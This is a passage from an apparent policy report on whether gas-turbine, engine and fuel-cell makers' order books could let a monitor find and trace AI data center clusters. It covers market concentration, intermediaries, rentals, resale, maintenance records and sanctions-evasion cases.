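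Four campuses also account for most of the capacity attributed to Caterpillar, INNIO and Bloom. Joule and Monarch make up 6 GW of Caterpillar's 8.8 GW, and the Vantage campus in Shackelford County makes up 2.58 GW of INNIO's 2.85 GW. Project Jupiter makes up 2.45 GW of Bloom's 3.85 GW, though its fuel cells still lack an air permit, so Thomas uses "permitted" loosely. One developer's decision can therefore move a manufacturer's share by several points. Joule, for example, has no tenant yet, and if it fell through, Caterpillar's share would drop from 33% to 21%.

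### Does GE Vernova's share include heavy-duty turbines?

It probably does, and this affects how much a monitor would see by watching only the heavy-duty manufacturers. Seven turbines are to generate up to 4.5 GW at Homer City, the site of a former coal plant in Pennsylvania, according to GE Vernova's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit announce country’s largest natural gas-powered data center* (2025). Enerdata's *GE Vernova wins turbine order for 4.5 GW gas-powered data center campus* identifies them as 7HA.02s, a heavy-duty model.

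Thomas includes Homer City among his 59 projects but doesn't break down GE Vernova's 8.6 GW. The other GE equipment he describes adds up to much less. Crusoe ordered 29 aeroderivatives totaling almost 1 GW, and its Goodnight campus in Texas is to have 933 MW. Another Texas developer bought 135 MW of used GE turbines. Even if GE had made every turbine running at xAI's sites around Memphis, that would add only 1.5 GW. This leaves about 5 GW unexplained, and Homer City would account for most of it.

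Without Homer City, GE Vernova's share falls from 32% to 18%, and Caterpillar's rises from 33% to 40%. The concentration index hardly changes, falling from 2,446 to about 2,390.

Homer City also shows the weakness of counting projects rather than capacity. Of the 59 projects Thomas found, it appears to be the only one planning heavy-duty turbines on site, but it would hold about 17% of the capacity in his table. Google's campus in Wyoming may be a second such project. Holbrook and colleagues report that it will combine 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells with more than 1 GW of Mitsubishi's heavy-duty J-class turbines.

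### Coverage as more companies report

The next table shows how much of the capacity in Thomas's count a monitor would see as more companies agreed to report all their orders. It starts with the three heavy-duty manufacturers and then adds other companies in order of size.

| Companies reporting all their orders | Coverage | Coverage without Homer City |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 32% | 18% |
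| And Caterpillar | 65% | 58% |
| And Bloom Energy | 79% | 75% |
| And INNIO | 90% | 88% |
| And ProEnergy | 94% | 93% |

Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi aren't among Thomas's top five, so the table counts their shares as zero. They hold some of the remaining 6% (7% without Homer City), so each row could be up to that much higher.

A monitor that began with the three turbine manufacturers would gain by far the most from adding Caterpillar, which would double or triple its coverage. After Caterpillar and INNIO, no other company would add more than about 5 percentage points. The starting coverage of 32% assumes that the three manufacturers report their smaller turbines too. If they reported only heavy-duty orders, coverage would be about 17%, all from Homer City.

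These figures measure coverage in megawatts, but a monitor may care more about how many sites it would notice. Coverage of sites could be higher, because some plants combine machines from several companies. Socrates South, Meta's plant in Ohio, would appear in Siemens Energy's orders even if Caterpillar reported nothing. But the figures also come from developers who had no reason to avoid any particular manufacturer. A buyer who wanted to stay unnoticed would try to avoid companies that report, so the figures are a poor guide to how many such buyers a monitor would catch.

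### Twenty-two manufacturers with large orders

Holbrook and colleagues count orders, which usually come before permits or at least don't wait for them. They track 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter AI computing, nearly three times the capacity on which Thomas's shares are based. Buyers ordered about 20 GW of that in the second quarter of 2026.

Orders can run far ahead of permits. Thomas's mid-2026 count includes 2.85 GW of INNIO engines, but INNIO's announced orders total about 6 GW. The power-service company VoltaGrid ordered 2.3 GW, which Power Magazine describes as the largest order in INNIO's history at the time, and then added 1.5 GW in February (INNIO, 2026). In July, INNIO announced a 1.1 GW order from a developer of very large data center campuses (INNIO, 2026), which added 620 MW in September (INNIO, 2026). Liberty Energy ordered another 450 MW. The total excludes 1.25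 GW of engine capacity that INNIO has set aside over three years for a reseller, Rehlko, partly for data centers.

The biggest manufacturers may have kept most of the market even if the number of manufacturers has grown. If the 22 include Thomas's five, and the other 17 supply 400 MW each, those 17 would hold 6.8 GW, or 9% of the 75 GW. The five could still hold about 90%.

The known orders to manufacturers outside the top five don't settle how many suppliers must be watched. Doosan has orders for 1.9 GW, Boom 1.2 GW, Mitsubishi more than 1 GW and Wärtsilä 0.8 GW, and one developer's permit application includes 0.6 GW of Everllence engines. Together these come to about 5.5 GW, over three times the amount outside the top five in Thomas's count. But that is only 7% of 75 GW, close to the 6% in Thomas's count. The true share is probably higher, because these are only the publicly known deals.

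The rise from 12 to 22 may also be slightly inflated. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues counted 12 suppliers with more than 400 MW each. Holbrook and colleagues describe both counts as covering manufacturers with "multi-hundred-MW" orders. If the count of 22 includes suppliers with smaller orders, some of the ten additions were already selling to data centers a year ago.

Orders are moving toward the least concentrated part of the market. Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine manufacturers have no open slots until after 2030 and that new orders have shifted sharply toward gas engines. Utilities compete for turbines but have less interest in engines, so engine makers have more to sell to AI companies. They write that the main beneficiaries have been dozens of engine suppliers with products from 0.5 MW to 20 MW.

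Fuel cells are the exception. Bloom has 3.8 GW of the tracked orders, and FuelCell Energy, the only other company mentioned in the source, has 0.03 GW, so Bloom's reports would cover about 99% of tracked fuel-cell orders.

### How much one order would stand out

A manufacturer is more likely to notice a buyer who takes a large share of its yearly output. The table compares three orders with the output of several companies. The 187 MW order is for a plant to power 100,000 H100s, the 29 MW order is for a plant to power an equivalent cluster of newer chips, and the third order is for 1 GW of generators.

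| Manufacturer and yearly output | 29 MW | 187 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Turbines, 2020–2024 average: 0.6 GW | 5% | 31% | 167% |
| Bloom, recent output: 1 GW | 3% | 19% | 100% |
| Bloom, target for end of 2026: 2 GW | 1.5% | 9% | 50% |
| INNIO, 2025: 3.5 GW | 0.8% | 5% | 29% |
| INNIO, plan for 2030: 10 GW | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| GE Vernova, planned: 24 GW | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

Every company on this list would notice a 1 GW order, which would take at least half a year's production at Bloom. Most would also notice a 187 MW order. Energy Connects' *Power Equipment Firm Innio Rises 23% After $2.43 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that INNIO's five largest customers brought in about 39% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That averages roughly 8% each, so a buyer taking 5% of the year's engines would not be far behind them.

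The 29 MW order, by contrast, would be seven Jenbacher engines, as many as a manufacturer might sell to a hospital group or a small municipal utility. The buyer also wouldn't need one of the 22 companies with large data center orders, because many other companies build high-speed gas engines, and none of them would need to expand its factory to supply a few dozen megawatts. For clusters this small, the monitor can't use either count to determine how many suppliers it has to watch.

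An order large enough to stand out to the manufacturer may still be hidden from a monitor. INNIO knows who ordered the 1.72 GW but has not named the buyer publicly, citing the data center industry's customary confidentiality. A monitor would need access to the order book, or a rule requiring the company to report large buyers.

Growing demand also makes individual buyers stand out less. *INNIO Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that INNIO's revenue from data center equipment rose to $463 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $38 million a year earlier. A large data center order would have surprised the company's sales staff in early 2025, but such orders now bring in about 40% of its revenue.

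### Sold-out order books and new factories

A shortage helps the monitor in one respect, because an order may be on the manufacturer's books for a year or more before any equipment reaches a site. When a manufacturer has sold its output years ahead, a new buyer has to negotiate for a production slot, pay a deposit and wait. INNIO's equipment backlog reached $7.96 billion in the third quarter, about twice its expected revenue for all of 2026. Bloom's 3.8 GW of data center orders would take nearly four years to build at 1 GW a year, or two years at its target rate.

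But a shortage also sends buyers to sellers the monitor may know less about. A developer who can't get a turbine from GE Vernova before 2030 will look for engines, a newer manufacturer or used equipment. This is a large part of why the number of manufacturers has grown so fast. In addition, some turbine buyers are speculators with no data center site, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, so a slot in the order book doesn't always correspond to a planned cluster.

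The shortage may ease as well. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capacity limits at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy proved far easier to overcome than many had feared. It forecasts that the US market for behind-the-meter data center equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. In a market that size, 187 MW would be less than 0.4% of a year's purchases.

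Earlier forecasts were much lower. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, quotes an estimate from the investment bank Jefferies that put the small gas turbine market at 8 to 10 GW through 2030. By mid-2026, the GE Vernova, Solar and ProEnergy turbines in Thomas's count already totaled nearly 8 GW, excluding Homer City.

Engine and fuel-cell makers are expanding fastest. Caterpillar plans to raise its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. INNIO said in remarks on its second-quarter results that it expects to release more production slots as its new capacity opens (INNIO, 2026). Wärtsilä is expanding more cautiously, spending €140 million to increase capacity by 35%, with the new production due to start in early 2028.

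The turbine manufacturers have been slower to expand, at least partly because they remember earlier busts. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, before orders collapsed. Its planned output of 24 GW a year would only return it to its 2007 to 2016 level, and as of late 2025 it intended to reach that output without enlarging its factories. Pandey and colleagues reported similar restraint at Siemens Energy, which planned to increase output from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030.

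If these plans hold, monitoring will get harder, because an order of a given size will make up a smaller share of a supplier's output. An order for 187 MW takes 5% of INNIO's 2025 output and would take 2% of its planned 2030 output. If AI demand falls, the planned capacity could go unbuilt, but there would also be fewer new clusters to find.

### New sellers, and what counts as a manufacturer

New sellers don't necessarily make the market harder to monitor right away. Boom Supersonic planned to produce 200 MW of turbines in 2027 and 1 GW in 2028, and Crusoe's 1.2 GW order takes all of it. A monitor that knew about this one order would know where Boom's planned output was going through 2028. Boom's reports would become more important after that, since the company aims to make 4 GW a year by 2030. This assumes the turbine works, and Boom was still testing it in December 2025.

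Established companies can also enter the US market quickly. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning as the shortage widens the choice of suppliers. Doosan had years of experience building steam turbines and Mitsubishi-designed gas turbines before it sold its own advanced model. Small engine makers can enter even more easily. Volvo Penta has introduced a natural gas engine that produces about 450 kW, the same output as each of the 813 units planned for Meta's El Paso site.

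The manufacturer isn't always obvious. Meta's supplier at El Paso is Enchanted Rock, but Thomas believes that another company, Generac, builds the generator sets. Enchanted Rock's sets use a V12 engine, which may come from a third company. If only the engine maker reports, the monitor might learn that someone bought 813 engines but not that they were going into power plants.

Rebuilt turbines create the same problem. Thomas describes the 20 turbines at Crusoe's Goodnight campus in one place as GE Vernova's LM6000s and in another as 13 units from ProEnergy and seven from Dynamis Power Solutions. GE built the aircraft engines that ProEnergy reuses, so GE Vernova's current order book might not include ProEnergy's machines. A reporting rule would have to specify whether it applies to the company that makes the engine, the one that assembles the generating unit, or both. Requiring reports from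 both would produce duplicate reports, which are easier to deal with than missing ones.

### Are there fewer companies upstream?

A monitor that can't follow every manufacturer might try to follow the makers of a part they all need. The best-documented case is the blades and vanes inside gas turbines. They must survive extreme heat at high speed, which takes special nickel alloys and very precise machining. Pandey and colleagues report that four companies dominate Western production: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters.

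These four companies don't know which data center a blade will serve. They sell to turbine manufacturers and to makers of civilian and military jet engines, and some of their blades replace worn ones in existing machines. Blade deliveries might still help a monitor check a turbine manufacturer's reports. If a manufacturer bought enough blades for 100 new turbines and reported selling 60, a monitor could ask about the other 40. This check would miss Boom, which makes its own blades, and companies that rebuild old engines with their existing parts.

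Engines are harder to monitor through their suppliers because they consist mostly of cast iron, steel and aluminum. Pandey and colleagues identify no group of engine suppliers comparable to the four blade makers, and the published evidence doesn't show whether a few companies dominate turbochargers or alternators, the part of a generator set that produces the current. Bloom discloses little about the materials in its fuel cells beyond the ceramics, but that matters less because a monitor could get nearly complete coverage from Bloom itself.

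Every gas plant also needs transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and disconnects circuits. Both are scarce, and the wait for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. But this scarcity doesn't mean that only a few companies make them. Data centers that get all their power from the grid also buy much of this equipment, so orders for it would mostly identify data centers rather than on-site power plants.

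### Batteries and foreign suppliers

Tesla supplies the batteries at the best-known sites, and Thomas estimates that xAI alone has bought about $430 million of its Megapacks. Tracking Tesla's orders would therefore reveal a good deal, but a site could instead buy storage from Wärtsilä, which also sells engines, or install used car batteries.

A battery order is also harder to notice than a generator order of the same size. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more than 20 GW of new batteries on the US grid each year. xAI's first 150 MW would be less than 1% of that, and grid batteries look much like those at a data center. These figures don't include Tesla's share of either market, so a monitor can't use them to calculate coverage for batteries as it can for generators.

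For generators, the US government could get most of the reports it needs from American companies, because Caterpillar, GE Vernova, Bloom and ProEnergy together have 83% of the capacity in Thomas's count. Most of the remaining reports would have to come from companies based abroad, though some, including INNIO, also have American factories. Wärtsilä builds all its engine types in Finland. For equipment made abroad, customs records could partly replace the manufacturer's cooperation.

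Chinese-owned companies already have a small share of this market. Hunterbrook Media found that a permit for OpenAI's Stargate program lists emergency generators from Baudouin, a French brand owned by Weichai, one of China's largest engine makers. The generators don't provide the site's main power, but they show that American developers will buy from a Chinese-owned company.

Thomas's shares cover only American projects. A developer in China, or in a country that buys most of its equipment from China, could choose from a quite different set of engine and battery makers. The five companies that supply 94% of identified capacity in the United States might supply very little in those markets.

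## Tracing an order to its site and user

A manufacturer that reports its orders can tell a monitor how many machines it has sold and to whom. The monitor also needs to know where the machines will run and whose chips they will power. The buyer's name may not be enough to establish either, because one company can buy the generators, another can own the data center and a third can train models there.

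The manufacturer learns more as a machine moves from the factory to the site. When a customer reserves a production slot, the manufacturer gets the customer's name, the model and a delivery date, but the customer may not have chosen a site yet. By the time the machine ships, the manufacturer must have a delivery address, though this could be a warehouse or a workshop that packs engines into containers. If the manufacturer's engineers install and test the machine, they see the site. They may still not learn who will use the computers, since the manufacturer can build, deliver and get paid without knowing.

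How much of this a monitor could learn from the manufacturer depends on how the machine reaches the site.

| Route | What the manufacturer usually knows | Who knows the site and user | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale to a data center company | The buyer, and the site by delivery | The buyer | Delivery papers and the data center lease |
| Sale to a power-service company | The power-service company, and the site if it delivers or installs there | The power-service company | The contract to supply power |
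| Rental or relocation of an existing machine | The original buyer, and perhaps where it last serviced the machine | The machine's owner | The rental agreement |
| Resale of a used machine or a delivery slot | The first buyer, and the new owner of a slot | The new owner | The bill of sale or slot transfer |

### Direct sales

Sellers sometimes name the buyer publicly. EnergyCapitalHTX reports that ERock, the generator company formerly called Enchanted Rock, told investors it will supply 470 MW of equipment to the AI developer Anthropic. A monitor could then ask Anthropic where the generators are going.

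One order can also cover many sites. NTT DATA, which runs data centers around the world, announced in November 2026 that it would install 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells across several projects in different countries, with the first shipments in 2027. Bloom might record this as a single order. A monitor would then have to follow the deliveries to find out how much capacity went to each site.

Other orders have a known site but an uncertain user. American Intelligence & Power Corporation ordered the 2 GW of Caterpillar engines for the Monarch campus in West Virginia, but Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have signed up for most of that capacity. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter power in roughly the first eight months of 2026, well over 2 GW of it through finished data centers leased from companies such as Crusoe. Crusoe buys its own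 turbines, so a turbine manufacturer could supply a Microsoft cluster without dealing with Microsoft.

The site may also be undisclosed, as in Bloom's agreement to supply fuel cells to Nebius at a US location. Thomas thinks they will probably go to Vineland, New Jersey, where Nebius had trouble getting a permit for gas engines. Holbrook and colleagues also report a switch to fuel cells at Nebius's New Jersey site. Bloom will know where it delivers them, so a rule requiring it to report delivery addresses would remove the need to guess.

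### Power-service companies

A sale to a power-service company adds another business between the manufacturer and the user. VoltaGrid is the best-known example. Holbrook and colleagues report that Williams and Solaris have also won very large contracts. These companies can lease out generators and truck in compressed gas while a permanent plant and pipeline are being built, so they may be at a site long before the equipment listed for it in the manufacturer's order book arrives.

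VoltaGrid's second large order from INNIO, in February 2026, was for 300 Jenbacher engines totaling 1.5 GW. INNIO described their destination only as "data center customers across the United States". VoltaGrid packages the engines into standard units of about 25 MW, which makes them easier to reassign between customers after it has placed the order. Even if INNIO's record of the sale were complete and accurate, a monitor would still have to find about 60 of these units.

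The same problem arises with resellers. Rehlko had already reserved 700 MW of engines before it expanded its arrangement with INNIO, according to INNIO (2026). Some of those engines may not have a final customer when INNIO schedules their production.

Utilities can also be intermediaries. Meta worked with the local utility, El Paso Electric, to contract with Enchanted Rock for its Texas plant. In January 2026 another utility, American Electric Power, exercised a $2.65 billion option to buy Bloom fuel cells. Thomas suspects the cells are for Project Jade, a Wyoming campus that Crusoe is developing with the pipeline company Tallgrass, but neither American Electric Power nor Bloom has confirmed this.

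The price is consistent with his guess. Project Jade is to have up to 900 MW of fuel cells, and at that capacity $2.65 billion is about $2,900 per kilowatt, just below the usual range for Bloom's products. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Google campus in Wyoming with 900 MW of Bloom cells, which is probably the same site. If both inferences are right, the chain runs from Bloom through a utility and a developer to Google, and Bloom's order book might show only the utility.

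The electricity contract is more useful than the equipment order for tracing the site and user, because a power-service company has to know where to deliver the power, how much the site needs and who will pay. On some projects, including certain Stargate sites, the tenant signs separate contracts for the data center and for power, so the power contract links the generators directly to the tenant. When the developer includes power in the lease, the tenant may be named only there.

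A monitor could therefore ask manufacturers to report their orders and power-service companies to report their contracts. Some manufacturers, such as Bloom and Enchanted Rock, would have to file both reports because they increasingly sell power as a service themselves. When they do, they know much more about the site than a company that only ships equipment.

### From the Jenbacher factory to OpenAI

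Stargate Frontier, the Vantage campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is an example of a complete chain from the engine maker to the user. It is part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. INNIO makes the engines. VoltaGrid buys them and will run the power plant. Vantage is building the campus, Oracle will operate the cloud computing there, and OpenAI will use it.

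Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a case study of the project, pieces this together from announcements and filings that each supplied a different link.

| Date | Announcement | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vantage and VoltaGrid agree on more than 1 GW of gas power | Developer and power supplier, for sites across North America |
| August 2025 | Vantage announces the Shackelford County campus | The site |
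| September 2025 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank include the campus in Stargate | The users |
| October 2025 | Oracle and VoltaGrid agree on 2.3 GW for Oracle's Texas AI data centers | Power supplier and cloud operator |
| October 2025 | INNIO announces a 2.3 GW order from VoltaGrid | The engine maker |

None of the five tied the engines to this campus. The October deal was for Oracle's data centers in Texas generally. INNIO announced its order as power for one of the world's largest data centers, but Microgrid Knowledge's *INNIO Secures its Largest Contract Ever to Energize AI Data Centers* notes that the company didn't name a customer for the electricity. An Oracle fact sheet confirmed that the campus would run on Jenbacher engines, and an air permit application then provided the models and numbers.

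A monitor relying only on INNIO's records in October 2025 would have known that VoltaGrid was buying 2.3 GW of engines for a very large data center. INNIO may well have known more than it announced. Delivery papers would later have pointed to Shackelford County, but the monitor would have had to learn of the connection to OpenAI from VoltaGrid, Vantage or Oracle. Names can also complicate the search, since VoltaGrid's plant goes by ABI-1, according to Archer in *Texas Regulators Clear 2,582-MW Gas Plant to Power Abilene's Massive AI Campus*.

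Sources also disagree about the number of engines. Holbrook and colleagues write that the campus will use more than 500 J624 engines of 4.25 MW each. Cleanview gives 620 engines in two models: up to 250 J620s of 3.22 MW and up to 370 J624s, rated at 4.80 MW in the application. Earlier reports gave a much lower figure because VoltaGrid's first permit covered only 210 engines. Of these, 197 were for the main supply and 13 for backup, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*. Texas replaced that permit in November 2026 with one for all 620 engines, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

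The two higher figures probably measure different things. At 4.25 MW each, the 2.3 GW order comes to 541 engines, which fits "more than 500". The permit sets a maximum of 2.58 GW and allows for a smaller model. VoltaGrid could install fewer engines than the permit allows, or make up the difference of about 280 MW from its second INNIO order, which includes both models.

Even the order doesn't make clear how many engines it covers. INNIO described it as 92 units of about 25 MW. If each unit has six 4.25 MW engines, the total is 552. But VoltaGrid's second order was 300 engines for 1.5 GW, or five engines per 25 MW. At that ratio, the 92 units would hold 460. A monitor who plans to compare an order with the engines on site should ask for a list of serial numbers, because capacity in megawatts doesn't reliably convert into a number of engines. Serial numbers would also help later if the owner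 moved or sold any of the engines.

### Rented and relocated machines

A cluster that rents its generators may not need a new order. According to Thomas, GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 trailer-mounted TM2500 turbines, which at 35 MW each comes to over 12 GW. Six of them could power the 100,000 H100s in the worked example. Many are presumably in use elsewhere, but any that become available may have been sold years ago to a buyer who had nothing to do with AI.

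Generators can also be moved and put to use between scheduled reports. VoltaGrid began bringing mobile generators to xAI's first Memphis site in June 2024, and the first group of chips had power by early September. If VoltaGrid had been required to report its fleet's locations quarterly, a monitor might have learned about the move only after the chips were running.

Oilfield companies are a particularly good source of such machines because drilling and pumping sites already use small turbines and gas engines. Good (2026) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who says these companies can supply data centers without changing their business model. They can get higher prices and longer contracts for the same equipment. An analyst at Barclays told her that oilfield companies can move machines across Texas directly from drilling areas such as the Permian Basin. So the manufacturer's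 records might still list a machine at an oil well after it has started powering chips.

The owner of a rental fleet knows where its machines are because it has to maintain them and collect rent. A monitor could require fleet owners to report any move to a site above a certain capacity. The main difficulty would be finding all the owners. VoltaGrid is easy to identify, as is Aggreko, a large generator rental company that recently extended its partnership with INNIO to 2031, but an oilfield contractor with six turbines is much harder to find.

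INNIO offers a platform, myplant, for managing engines remotely. If a relocated engine stays connected to such a system, the manufacturer may be able to see that it has moved or started running around the clock. An owner can hide this by disconnecting the engine, although that could make maintenance harder.

Public filings may not reveal an order's site and user. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines at its Southaven plant for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary.

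### Used machines and delivery slots

When one owner sells equipment to another, the manufacturer's records can stop showing which site it is for. Fermi America, the developer of Project Matador in Texas, bought six Siemens SGT-800 turbines that were still in their crates. According to Thomas, they came from Firebird LNG, which had ordered them for another project. A monitor reading Siemens Energy's original order would have seen a liquefied natural gas company as the buyer and had little reason to associate the turbines with AI. Fermi also bought three older GE gas turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey.

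The potential supply of used machines is large. The US Energy Information Administration has estimated that engines from retired aircraft at an Air Force storage site in Arizona could provide up to 40 GW of generating capacity. Much of this may never be usable, since the engines have been out of service for more than ten years on average and their condition is unclear. Even so, a monitor tracking converted aircraft engines would need sales records from their former owners as well as orders for new turbines.

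Buyers also resell their places in the manufacturer's queue. A developer whose project fails or falls behind can sell its delivery slot to someone who needs a turbine sooner. In the clearest public example Holbrook and colleagues found, a slot sold for 16% more than the turbine's fixed price, or 46% more once all other costs were included. At an original price of $100 million, the new owner would have paid $146 million in total.

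Slot sales are easier to trace than sales of used machines. The turbine is still in the factory or not yet built, so the manufacturer has to find out who the new owner is before delivering it. A monitor would need an updated report at that point, because the name on the original order no longer identifies the user.

The queue also includes orders that aren't tied to a data center. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who pay deposits on turbines or promise to buy a minimum number without a site for them. Some plan to profit from the shortage by reselling. This happens mostly with turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, which are scarce and easy to resell, and less with gas engines.

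Some turbine orders are speculative, so a monitor that counts each large order as a future cluster will look for clusters that don't exist. But if it stops following an order because the buyer has no site, it may miss a later buyer's cluster that uses the machine. It makes sense to leave such orders open and check them again when the delivery date approaches or the slot is transferred to another buyer.

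### Ordinary buyers

Most organizations that buy generators aren't building AI clusters. ERock lists utilities, manufacturers, health care systems and government organizations among its customers. Bloom Energy sells to chip factories, utilities, hospitals, college campuses and retailers. Oil and gas companies buy engines to generate electricity and to drive pipeline compressors. Some factories use a gas engine's heat as well as its power.

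INNIO's accounts allow a rough estimate of this ordinary demand. The company sold $38 million of equipment for data centers in the third quarter of 2025. Its total equipment sales in the previous quarter, the closest available comparison, were $354 million, so data centers accounted for about a tenth. INNIO could build about 3.5 GW of engines that year. If nine-tenths of that capacity went to ordinary customers, they took about 3 GW, enough for a hundred 29 MW clusters.

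The true number of orders that could be confused with a cluster's is probably well below a hundred, because INNIO's capacity isn't the same as its output, some of the engines drive compressors instead of generating electricity, and many orders are for only one or two machines. But that number covers only one manufacturer's ordinary business, and the operator of a 29 MW cluster could buy from many others.

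Ordinary demand doesn't seem to have changed much since then. INNIO's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.17 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St. Data center equipment accounted for $463 million of that. If maintenance and other services brought in about $370 million, as they did in the previous quarter, equipment for other customers brought in around $340 million. The comparable figure for 2025 was about $316 million. Almost all the growth therefore came from data centers, and a large new order for INNIO equipment is now much more likely to be for a data center.

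An order for a data center isn't necessarily for AI. POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026) reports that Equinix, which mainly rents space in conventional data centers, has installed more than 100 MW of Bloom fuel cells over a decade. Conventional data centers also keep many emergency generators. The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* notes that a single site in Texas can have dozens of emergency diesel engines totaling more than 150 MW. That is close to the 187 MW needed to run 100,000 H100s continuously, so sales figures that don't separate diesel from gas, or backup from main supply, could not distinguish such a site from an AI cluster powered by gas engines.

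An order can mention AI and an off-grid plant without involving a cluster. Bloom is supplying fuel cells for an isolated power system at a factory in Fremont, California, where the Taiwanese company MiTAC makes AI servers. Bloom has sold about 250 MW to nearly two dozen customers in what it calls AI infrastructure, a group that includes manufacturers like MiTAC. That averages a little over 10 MW each, enough for a cluster of 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. A monitor would have to find out what each customer does in the building before it could rule out a cluster there.

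### How commercial trackers do it

Investors and equipment suppliers also want to know which orders are real, and research companies sell that information. Holbrook and colleagues explain that SemiAnalysis assigns each binding order in its 75 GW count to a project and leaves out hundreds of gigawatts that developers have only announced. The company also tracks permits and each manufacturer's capacity, orders and deliveries every quarter.

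Assigning orders to projects should exclude speculators who have no site, but it can't exclude projects that fail after ordering. Holbrook and colleagues say firm orders from failed projects have helped create the market in used slots. The 75 GW is therefore best read as equipment that has a planned use but may not run at a particular site.

SemiAnalysis sells the full data to subscribers. It publicly defines what it counts but doesn't explain how it matches an order to a site or chooses between conflicting evidence. Withholding these methods makes commercial sense, but outsiders can't easily check the 75 GW figure or estimate how many orders the tracker misses as a result. Subscribers have a strong interest in accuracy, which is some reassurance, though they care most about the large projects that move markets.

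Thomas and his colleagues at Cleanview analyzed hundreds of permit documents, company filings with the US securities regulator, utility filings and press releases, then checked the projects on satellite images. They often learned more about the equipment from permits than from the developers' announcements. But they couldn't confirm who would receive American Electric Power's fuel cells or identify the site for Nebius's, and they describe a deal between Anthropic and the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas as a rumor.

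These trackers succeed without any legal power to demand records, which is encouraging for a monitor that would have it. But most of the companies they track want investors to know about their deals. ERock has just gone public and benefits from naming Anthropic as a customer. INNIO publicizes its record orders even when it withholds the buyer's name. VoltaGrid, Oracle and Vantage all had commercial reasons to announce the deals that reveal the Frontier chain.

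Developers often keep projects secret locally, which can delay opposition. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that many developers require nondisclosure agreements when dealing with local governments and residents. An ordinary developer may keep a project secret for a few months before announcing it to investors, but a developer violating an international agreement would never announce it, and trackers would lose much of the evidence they now rely on.

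### What maintenance reveals

Generators that run continuously need parts and mechanics throughout their lives, which gives a monitor another chance to find machines it lost track of after the sale. Manufacturers schedule major work by running hours. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Caterpillar engines typically need a top-end overhaul (work on the cylinder heads and nearby parts) at 20,000 hours and a major overhaul at 80,000. Jenbacher engines can need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours.

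An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year reaches 20,000 hours in two and a half years. If the worked example's 187 MW plant used 94 Caterpillar engines of 2 MW each, it would need about 38 top-end overhauls a year on average. An emergency generator that ran 100 hours a year would take 200 years to need its first overhaul. If an operator claimed that a site's 94 engines were for backup but regularly bought overhaul parts for them, the purchases would suggest that the engines ran far more than backup engines normally do.

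Parts orders would help much less in telling a cluster from a factory or an oilfield, where engines can also run around the clock. They would also arrive late, since a developer could train models for more than two years before the first top-end overhaul, and a 60,000-hour overhaul would come only after seven and a half years. Routine work such as changing oil and spark plugs comes sooner, but it uses common parts that a large maintenance company may already have in stock.

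The volume of ordinary maintenance adds to the difficulty. INNIO has about 44 GW of engines in service, according to Renaissance Capital's *Natural gas engines producer INNIO Holding files for an estimated $1.5 billion* (2026). A 187 MW plant would be 0.4% of that, so its parts orders wouldn't stand out unless the manufacturer recorded where each part was going.

A full maintenance contract is a better source. The unnamed buyer of 1.72 GW of INNIO engines has signed one for its first 500 MW. INNIO says the contract covers all spare parts and labor through a major overhaul. At 8,000 running hours a year, INNIO would be servicing that site for at least seven years, and it would need to know where the engines were. But customers can do their own maintenance or hire another company, so a monitor couldn't count on every large plant having such a contract.

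Fuel cells are the easiest to trace because Bloom does most of the installation and maintenance on its systems, using staff it trained. If a customer moved or resold the fuel cells, whoever ran them would probably still need Bloom to service them. ERock also maintains much of its own equipment, and ProEnergy has a large staff that can maintain its turbines. These companies could report each year where their machines are operating, which would reveal moves that a report at the time of sale would miss. They might still not know who uses the computers their machines power.

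### When a buyer lies

Tracing an order is harder under sanctions than in the commercial market, because some buyers have a reason to deceive the manufacturer. In the best-known case, Siemens sold four heavy-duty turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a power plant on the Taman peninsula in southern Russia. European sanctions barred their use in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, and Siemens said its contract did too.

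The turbines went to Crimea anyway. Siemens confirmed this in July 2017, after Reuters had reported the transfer, and said that someone had modified the machines and moved them against its will. Siemens had known the buyer, the model and the declared site, but couldn't tell from these where the turbines would end up. Two new power plants in Crimea started running on them the following year without Siemens's cooperation.

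A buyer can also name a false user from the start. In a 2019 US prosecution, a Russian company wanted an American-made turbine worth about $17 million for an Arctic drilling platform. According to the prosecutors, the people arranging the purchase told the manufacturer that a company near Atlanta would use it. A monitor that only collected the manufacturer's customer declarations would have recorded an ordinary American sale.

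Both cases involved single machines or a small group of large ones. Generator sets are easier to divert because they are smaller and because dealers routinely buy them for stock before they have a customer. Since 2022, much of the Western equipment that reaches Russia despite export controls has passed through dealers in third countries. The same route would suit a buyer who needed seven Jenbacher engines for a small cluster and could buy them from two or three dealers.

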